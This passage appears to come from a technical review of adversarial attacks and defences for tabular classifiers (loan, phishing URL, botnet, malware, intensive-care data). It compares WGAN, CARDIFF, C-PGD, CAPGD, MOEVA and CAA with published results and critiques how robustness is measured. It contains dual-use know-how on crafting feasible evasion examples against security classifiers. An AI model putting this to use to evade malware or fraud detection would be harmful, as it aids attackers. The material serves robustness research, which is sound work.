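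Besides URL and WiDS, the datasets were Heloc (home-equity credit) and FSP (faults in steel plates). The table shows feasible success rates for WGAN and three existing attacks against RLN, one of the target networks. The second column gives RLN's error rate on unaltered rows. Those errors appear to count towards the success rates, so an attack that changed nothing would have a success rate about equal to the error rate.

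| Dataset | No attack | WGAN, no layer | Layer on final rows | Layer in training | C-PGD | CAPGD | MOEVA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| URL | 4% | 73% | 73% | 52% | 94% | 83% | 86% |
| WiDS | 19% | 3% | 7% | 17% | 45% | 41% | 45% |
| Heloc | 28% | 31% | 93% | 46% | 27% | 32% | 99% |
| FSP | 24% | 30% | 70% | 73% | 23% | 25% | 92% |

The layer helped most on Heloc and FSP. In the earlier paper, an ordinary WGAN violated constraints in 57.0% of rows on Heloc and 70.7% on FSP. The rate on URL was only 11.1%, so the layer had less to correct there. On WiDS, WGAN did worse than leaving the rows unchanged, with or without the layer. The attack must have turned some rows that the model already misclassified into failures, either by exceeding the budget or by restoring the correct prediction. The published rates don't separate these two causes.

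Across all generators, datasets and target networks, adding the layer to the final rows raised the success rate in 38 of 48 cases, and including it in training did so in 37. For WGAN, the only generator that clearly worked as an attack, adding the layer at the end did better in six cases, training with it did better in four, and two were ties. Training with the layer should have an advantage, because the generator can learn how the layer will change its output. Dyrmishi and colleagues leave explaining this result to future work. One possible reason is that clamped features have zero gradient.

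These late corrections worked far better than FENCE's repair of finished image attacks. Inequalities may explain part of the difference, because clamping a value to its limit often requires only a small change, while restoring an equation can undo most of the attack.

WGAN beat both gradient attacks on Heloc and FSP against all three target networks, but it never beat MOEVA on either dataset. The comparison slightly favours WGAN because it uses the best of WGAN's three versions in each case.

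C-PGD also did better than CAPGD on URL and WiDS against all three networks, although it had hardly any effect on those datasets in the CAPGD paper. This is further evidence that C-PGD's poor results in that paper came from its settings.

The perturbation budget is unclear because the text gives an L2 limit of 0.05 and the results caption gives 0.5. The larger value is more plausible, because no attack in the CAPGD paper came close to a 94% success rate against RLN on URL even with a budget of 0.25.

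Once trained, WGAN with the layer takes at most 0.16 seconds per dataset to produce rows, but training on WiDS took 5.2 minutes without the layer and 24.5 minutes with it. At the speed reported in the CAPGD paper, that training time would allow roughly 300 to 700 CAPGD runs, ignoring differences in hardware. A generator therefore saves time only if the attacker uses it repeatedly against the same model.

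### CARDIFF: denoising and constraint steps

*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed clamping rules with a trained diffusion model. Such a model learns to predict the noise added to real rows. Subtracting the prediction from a noisy row gives an estimate of the clean row, and repeating this in small steps moves the row towards realistic data.

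Their method, CARDIFF, alternates PGD steps, which raise the classification loss, with denoising steps that include a correction for the constraints. The total violation is

$$\Phi(x)=\sum_{r=1}^{6} c_r(x)^2,$$

where c_r measures how far the row is from satisfying rule r. Let x′ be the row after a denoising step, x̂ the model's estimate of the clean row, and d the direction of length 1 in which Φ falls fastest. CARDIFF then moves the row to x′ + γd, where

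$$\gamma = \frac{\langle \hat{x}-x',\, d\rangle + \lambda\,\Phi(x')\,\|\nabla\Phi(x')\|}{1+\lambda\,\|\nabla\Phi(x')\|^2}.$$

The angle brackets denote the part of the move towards x̂ that lies along d. The weight λ sets how much the constraint violation matters compared with staying close to x̂.

Suppose two meters must agree, so Φ = (x₁ − x₂)², and x′ is (3, 1). With a very large λ, the step moves the row to (2.5, 1.5), which halves the difference from 2 to 1. Further steps would reduce it to 0.5 and then 0.25, so it would become small without reaching zero.

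With λ = 0, the step depends only on the diffusion model's estimate. If x̂ is (2.5, 2.1), the row moves to (2.2, 1.8), where its readings differ by 0.4, as they do in x̂. If x̂ is (3.5, 1), γ is negative and the row moves to (3.25, 0.75), which increases the difference to 2.5. The printed formula can therefore reverse the correction when λ = 0, although Dogoulis and colleagues write that the correction is "softened" when the estimate and the constraint disagree.

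They report that a λ close to zero usually works well. With such a λ, the constraint step is only as accurate as the diffusion model's estimate.

CARDIFF can handle non-linear constraints as long as they are differentiable. The learned estimates can also help it cross barriers that would trap ordinary gradient descent, as Dogoulis and colleagues show on a two-dimensional test function. It can still end in the wrong minimum if it starts too far from the training data.

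### The comparison on loan data

Dogoulis and colleagues compare CARDIFF with PGD, C-PGD and CAPGD on LCLD, repeating each experiment five times:

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Mean violation Φ |
|---|---:|---:|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| C-PGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

CARDIFF has by far the lowest mean constraint violation. It fools the model more often than PGD but less often than CAPGD. Dogoulis and colleagues conclude that CARDIFF's examples fool the model as well as PGD's while following the constraints much more closely.

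However, they never define robust accuracy. If they excluded infeasible examples, as the CAPGD paper by Simonetto and colleagues does, PGD would have needed to produce many feasible ones to reach 46.6%. But the 2021 C-PGD experiments and *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* both found that PGD's feasible success rate on LCLD was 0%.

The comparison doesn't report the network's accuracy before the attack, which would help to settle this. The data come from the *TabularBench* benchmark (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), where five networks with standard training classify 66.4% to 69.5% of unaltered LCLD rows correctly. If the network in the CARDIFF experiment is similar, PGD lowered its accuracy by about 20 points, almost certainly with infeasible examples. The reported robust accuracy therefore probably counts every misclassified output as a success, even if it is infeasible.

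To confirm CARDIFF's advantage over PGD, one also has to check that its changes stay within the perturbation budget. The published procedure ends with a refinement and doesn't clip the row to the budget afterwards, so some of its changes may be larger than PGD's.

### Average violation and feasibility

A mean violation of 1.841 doesn't determine how many rows are feasible. Out of 100 rows, 99 could satisfy every rule while one has a violation of 184.1, or all 100 could have a violation of 1.841 and none would be feasible.

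The ranking of the attacks can be just as misleading. CAPGD has the highest mean violation in the table, 157.8, but its feasibility rate could still be 99%. One row in every 100 with a violation of about 15,780 would produce that mean if the other rows had none. Because Φ squares the errors, a single rule that is off by about 126 units would produce a violation that large.

This example is extreme, but the high mean looks odd given CAPGD's results elsewhere. In the 2024 experiments, where only feasible examples counted as successes, CAPGD succeeded against RLN on almost every loan it attacked, so nearly all of those rows must have ended up feasible. Its repair function should also keep the violation of the instalment formula close to zero. Either a few rows dominate the mean, or the CARDIFF experiment used different settings or constraints for CAPGD.

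Even a violation of exactly zero wouldn't establish feasibility on this dataset. Φ includes six rules, while *TabularBench* lists nine for LCLD. Φ also leaves out immutable features, bounds and whole-number types.

The power-grid experiment in the same paper shows how much error can remain after refinement. There, CARDIFF corrects predicted voltages to fit the power-flow equations. On a 14-node grid, it reduced the largest mismatch in active power from an average of 111 megawatts to 14.5, but the equations require a mismatch of zero, which a standard numerical solver achieves.

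Dogoulis and colleagues don't test the obvious next step for the loan data, which is to recompute the instalment after the last refinement and then check each row for misclassification, feasibility and distance. Recomputing should change little if the refinement has already brought the instalment close to the correct value.

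## Effects on robustness estimates and adversarial training

Developers run attacks like these to measure a model's robustness and also to improve it. Adversarial training includes adversarial examples in a model's training so that it learns to classify them correctly. In the standard form, from Mądry and colleagues, the model minimises its loss on the worst change that an attack can find:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

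In adversarial training, the attack runs repeatedly as the model changes. Adversarial retraining is simpler because the developer attacks a finished model once, adds the resulting examples to the training data with their correct labels, and trains again.

### Retraining on feasible examples

In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues tested retraining on the loan network (LCLD). They chose training loans for which both C-PGD and MOEVA had found a feasible adversarial example, then trained one copy of the network on C-PGD's examples and another on MOEVA's. For each loan, they used the MOEVA candidate that the network misclassified most confidently. The attacks in the final test had four times the budget used to make the training examples.

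The table shows feasible success rates. The last row is a different defence, described below.

| Defence | C-PGD | MOEVA |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 9.85% | 97.48% |
| Retraining on C-PGD examples | 8.78% | 94.90% |
| Retraining on MOEVA examples | 2.70% | 85.20% |
| Added features and constraints | 0% | 80.43% |

Training on C-PGD's examples gave little protection even against C-PGD. MOEVA's examples worked better, although both sets came from the same loans and satisfied the same constraints, so feasibility can't explain the difference. Choosing the examples the model misclassified most confidently may have helped. The training set was also small because it used only loans on which C-PGD succeeded. When Simonetto and colleagues retrained on a larger set of MOEVA examples, MOEVA's success rate fell to 82.00%.

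The length of the search affects how good a defence looks. MOEVA reached a success rate of 84% after 12 generations against the original network, but needed 100 generations to reach that rate against a defended one. Retraining on C-PGD examples helped mainly in the early generations, so a tester who stopped MOEVA early would have overestimated the benefit of retraining.

The effect of retraining on MOEVA examples varied widely across other models. MOEVA's success rate fell from 100% to 0.8% on the neural network for botnet detection and from 41.51% to 3.90% on a random forest for loans, but only from 39.30% to 37.69% on a random forest for malware.

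### Added constraints as a defence

The other defence adds constraints that the attacker must satisfy. It takes pairs of important mutable features and adds a binary feature for each pair, which is 1 if exactly one of the two values is at or above its average in the training data. A new constraint requires the added feature to match this definition.

Suppose two features have averages of 10 and 50, and a row has the values 8 and 60. Only the second is above average, so the added feature is 1. If an attack raises the first value to 11, both are above average and the added feature must become 0. The added feature is also an input to the model, so this change can affect the prediction.

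Simonetto and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the added features and constraints. The features' definition jumps between 0 and 1, so it provides no useful gradient for the attack, and C-PGD's success rate falls to zero. That alone would be weak evidence of robustness, because the model might be just as easy to fool by other means.

The defence does more than block gradients. MOEVA doesn't use gradients, and its success rate against the loan network still fell by 17 percentage points. Against random forests, which have no gradients to block, its success rate fell from 41.51% to 19.73% on loans, from 31.89% to 20.99% on phishing addresses and from 39.30% to 28.52% on malware. It rose slightly on botnet traffic, from 5.41% to 6.63%.

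Some of this protection may come from how the experiment measures distance. Switching a yes/no feature is an L2 change of 1, but the loan budget was 0.2. If the distance includes the added features, the attack can't switch any of them. The formula for choosing features gives five on the loan data, which make ten pairs. Moving only one of the five across its average switches four added features, so the attack would have to leave all five on their original sides or move all five across.

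The same problem could explain why the defence reduced MOEVA's success rate from 100% to 0% on the botnet network. The formula gives 19 features there, and moving one across its average switches 18 added features. This is an L2 change of 4.24, just over the budget of 4.

A real system would calculate the added features itself, so they shouldn't count towards the attacker's budget. A fairer test would measure distance over the original features only and let the attack recompute the added ones after each change, as it already does with the loan instalment. Without such a test, we can't tell how much of the protection is real.

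Combining this defence with retraining lowered MOEVA's success rate on the loan network to 77.43%. In TabularBench, Simonetto and colleagues later tested only adversarial training and data augmentation, arguing that attackers who know about other kinds of defence have always defeated them.

### Training on infeasible examples

Feasible examples take longer to generate. PGD takes 0.12 seconds to generate a botnet example, and FENCE takes 0.95 seconds. For malware, PGD takes 0.002 seconds and AIMED takes 45 seconds. AIMED is a search attack that modifies actual program files and runs them to check that they still work.

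Adversarial training can use examples that ignore the domain constraints, which take less compute to generate. In principle these could be enough, because a model that resists every change within the budget also resists the feasible ones. But the model learns only from the examples that the attack finds, and these may be far from the ones a real attacker would use.

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) compares the two kinds of training in three domains. For text, the unrealistic attack misspells words, and the realistic one, TextFooler, replaces them with synonyms. The table shows accuracy against the realistic attack.

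| Domain | Realistic attack | No defence | Trained on cheap examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

On botnet traffic, none of the PGD examples satisfied the constraints, but training on them protected the network as well as training on FENCE examples did. The same happened with two other botnets, Rbot and Virut. PGD training also harmed ordinary performance less. On Virut, the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.79 with PGD training and to 0.72 with FENCE training.

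Dyrmishi and colleagues explain this by comparing the directions in which the two attacks move each row. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.88 to 0.97. On Neris, both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the bytes sent on port 443. The infeasible examples therefore trained the network against the weakness that FENCE exploits. However, FENCE is also a gradient attack, and the experiment doesn't include a search attack, which might have found other weaknesses.

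Training on feasible feature vectors doesn't always improve robustness either. Dyrmishi and colleagues also retrained the malware model on MOEVA examples, all of which satisfied the listed constraints. Its accuracy against AIMED was 75.8%, slightly below that of the undefended model. Using four times as many examples from PGD or MOEVA made no difference.

The MOEVA and AIMED examples pointed in quite different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.39. AIMED's changes were also far larger, averaging 42 times the distance from the original program to the nearest correctly classified benign one, compared with 0.02 times for MOEVA's. MOEVA's small budget may therefore explain the failure as well as any constraints missing from the list.

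### PGD training tested with CAA

The FENCE experiment did not show whether PGD training also protects against search attacks. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues answered this by running CAA, which combines CAPGD with MOEVA, on networks trained with plain PGD. The table shows robust accuracy with standard and PGD training.

| Network | URL | LCLD | WiDS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TabTransformer | 8.9 → 56.7 | 7.9 → 70.3 | 45.9 → 65.1 |
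| RLN | 10.8 → 56.2 | 0.0 → 63.0 | 60.9 → 66.6 |
| VIME | 49.5 → 69.8 | 2.4 → 10.4 | 50.3 → 52.1 |
| STG | 58.0 → 90.0 | 53.6 → 12.1 | 63.8 → 45.2 |
| TabNet | 11.0 → 91.8 | 0.4 → 0.0 | 5.3 → 58.4 |

PGD training helped in most cases, although PGD's examples rarely satisfy the constraints. It raised VIME's robust accuracy on the botnet data from 40.8% to 94.0%. RLN improved on the loan data, while its accuracy on all loans, good and bad, fell only from 64.1% to 62.8%.

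Some of the other figures are misleading because they cover only the attacked class. After PGD training, TabNet labelled every loan as good, so there were no correctly classified bad loans left to attack. STG correctly classified only 15.6% of bad loans even without an attack.

The opposite error makes a useless model look robust. On the intensive-care data (WiDS), PGD-trained TabNet correctly predicted 98.4% of deaths before the attack and 58.4% after it. But the full results in TabularBench show that the model classified only 10.4% of all patients correctly, because it predicted death for almost everyone. On URL, where TabNet has the highest robust accuracy in the table, its precision and recall imply that it flags about 59% of legitimate addresses as phishing. A tester therefore also needs the error rate on the other class.

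PGD training helped far more here than retraining on C-PGD's feasible examples did in 2021. Adversarial training keeps generating new examples while retraining uses a fixed set, and this difference may matter more than whether the examples are feasible. But the networks and budgets also differ. A test of feasibility alone would train the same network once on PGD examples and once on CAPGD examples, with everything else unchanged.

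### TabularBench and attackers who don't know the constraints

TabularBench extends these tests to more than 200 models. It covers the four datasets from the CAA paper and a malware dataset, the same five networks, and both standard and adversarial training. Some models are also trained on synthetic rows, which come from five generators or from Cutmix, a method that mixes the features of two rows from the same class.

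Simonetto and colleagues attacked the models both with and without knowledge of the relations between features. In both tests, an infeasible output counts as a failed attack, so the test without this knowledge represents an attacker who doesn't know the rules but faces a system that enforces them. The table shows robust accuracy for networks with standard training and no synthetic rows.

| Network | LCLD, rules unknown | LCLD, rules known | URL, rules unknown | URL, rules known |
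|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 82.5 | 8.9 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 90.1 | 10.8 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 53.3 | 49.5 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 59.6 | 58.0 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 29.9 | 11.0 |

On the loan data, STG moves from last place to first when the attacker knows the rules. The first column is identical to each network's accuracy without an attack, so it contains no information about robustness. On URL, RLN and TabTransformer have the two highest scores when the attacker doesn't know the rules and the two lowest when the attacker does.

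An attack can sometimes succeed without information about the domain constraints. Against STG and VIME on the URL dataset, such an attack was almost as strong as one that had this information. After adversarial training, the gap between the two attacks on URL was less than 3 points for all five networks. An attack can satisfy URL's relations by chance, but it rarely satisfies the equations in the loan data that way.

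On the loan data, testing a defence with an attack that ignores the domain constraints can hide the defence's failure. After PGD training, VIME's robust accuracy is 65.5% under such an attack, the same as its accuracy before the attack, but 10.4% under an attack that takes the constraints into account. Adding synthetic rows from TVAE during adversarial training raised the 10.4% to 66.1%, while accuracy on all loans fell from 65.1% to 62.8%. No source of synthetic rows was best for every network and dataset.

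Simonetto and colleagues also report that accuracy before an attack correlates more strongly with accuracy after it when networks are adversarially trained. On the loan data, the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.76. If both accuracies cover only bad loans, as they do in the detailed results, part of this correlation could arise because some networks flag more loans than others.

The malware networks kept at least 92% accuracy under CAA even without a defence. This is weak evidence of robustness, because each constraint involves most of the dataset's 24,222 features, which makes feasible examples hard to find. CAA took up to 67 minutes to attack 1,000 rows.

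### Tabular foundation models

TabularBench doesn't include tabular foundation models, which learn from many synthetic tables and then classify new data without further training, using labelled rows that the user supplies as context. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two of these models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with CAPGD and CAA. The attacker knew the models' weights and the context but could change only the rows being classified.

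On the loan data, CAA reduced accuracy to 8.5% for TabPFNv2 and 10.2% for TabICL, compared with 52.6% for STG, the most robust of the specialised models. These figures again cover only the attacked class.

Djilani and colleagues also tried two defences. One fine-tunes the model's weights on adversarial examples, and the other keeps them fixed and gradually replaces context rows with adversarial versions. Replacing context rows worked better, raising robust accuracy on the loan data from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%.

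That is still well below the 81.5% they cite for an adversarially trained STG. But the closest match in TabularBench, an STG also trained on synthetic rows from CTGAN, has a robust accuracy of 81.2% and classifies only 50.5% of all loans correctly. If the 81.5% comes from that model, much of the model's advantage may come from flagging too many loans.

The study shows that attackers could use foundation models to prepare attacks on other systems, though it adds no new way to handle constraints. Adversarial examples made for a foundation model also fooled random forests and XGBoost, both tree-based models, and to a lesser extent ordinary neural networks. An example stays feasible even if it fails to fool the second model, because feasibility depends only on the row.

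The chosen datasets leave out the hardest constraints. The foundation models accept at most 500 features, which excludes the botnet data. Djilani and colleagues also decided against using CaFA because its constraint-mining software couldn't handle their datasets.

### Kernel machines

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses CaFA on the same three datasets as the original CaFA paper. It compares a neural network with two kernel methods and concludes that kernel machines are naturally more robust.

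Most of the evidence comes from images, where the difference in robust accuracy reached 40 percentage points with several classes and 70 with two. The paper also checks the image results with an attack that doesn't need the model's gradients, in case the gradients are misleading. For tabular data, it lists only CaFA, so a high score there could also mean that CaFA's gradient stage or its solver failed. Running MOEVA under the same learned constraints would help rule this out.

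### Query-based attacks on a tree model

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) introduces AURORA, a testing tool that relies mainly on query-based attacks, which use only a model's outputs. The paper's experiment attacks a tree-based CatBoost model that classifies network traffic from two numerical and two categorical features.

The constraints cover only whole numbers and one-hot categories, and the image attacks enforce them by rounding after they finish. The paper leaves dependencies between features to future work. Even these simple constraints greatly weakened HopSkipJump, an image attack, which changed 81.8% of the model's predictions without them and 42.9% with them. A2PM, an attack designed for tabular data, changed 89.2% while keeping its categories valid.

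AURORA combines the results into a score from 0 to 100, where a higher number means a more robust model:

| Attacks used | Average over attacks | Strongest attacks only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original versions, without rules | 83 | 73 |
| Versions with rules, plus A2PM | 65 | 13 |

AURORA labels the same model "very robust" in one test and "not robust" in another. The constrained tests give lower scores partly because they include A2PM and partly because AURORA gives very little weight to unrealistic examples. One of the attacks never succeeded, so including it in the average raises the score and hides the model's weakness.

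AURORA also applies its penalty for unrealistic examples to only two of the score's three parts. The third part, the drop in accuracy, counts every misclassified row in full, however implausible. It accounts for almost all of the 27 points the model loses against the strongest attacks without rules. If AURORA excluded infeasible rows entirely, as TabularBench does, the model would score close to 100 in that test, even though A2PM can change most of its predictions.
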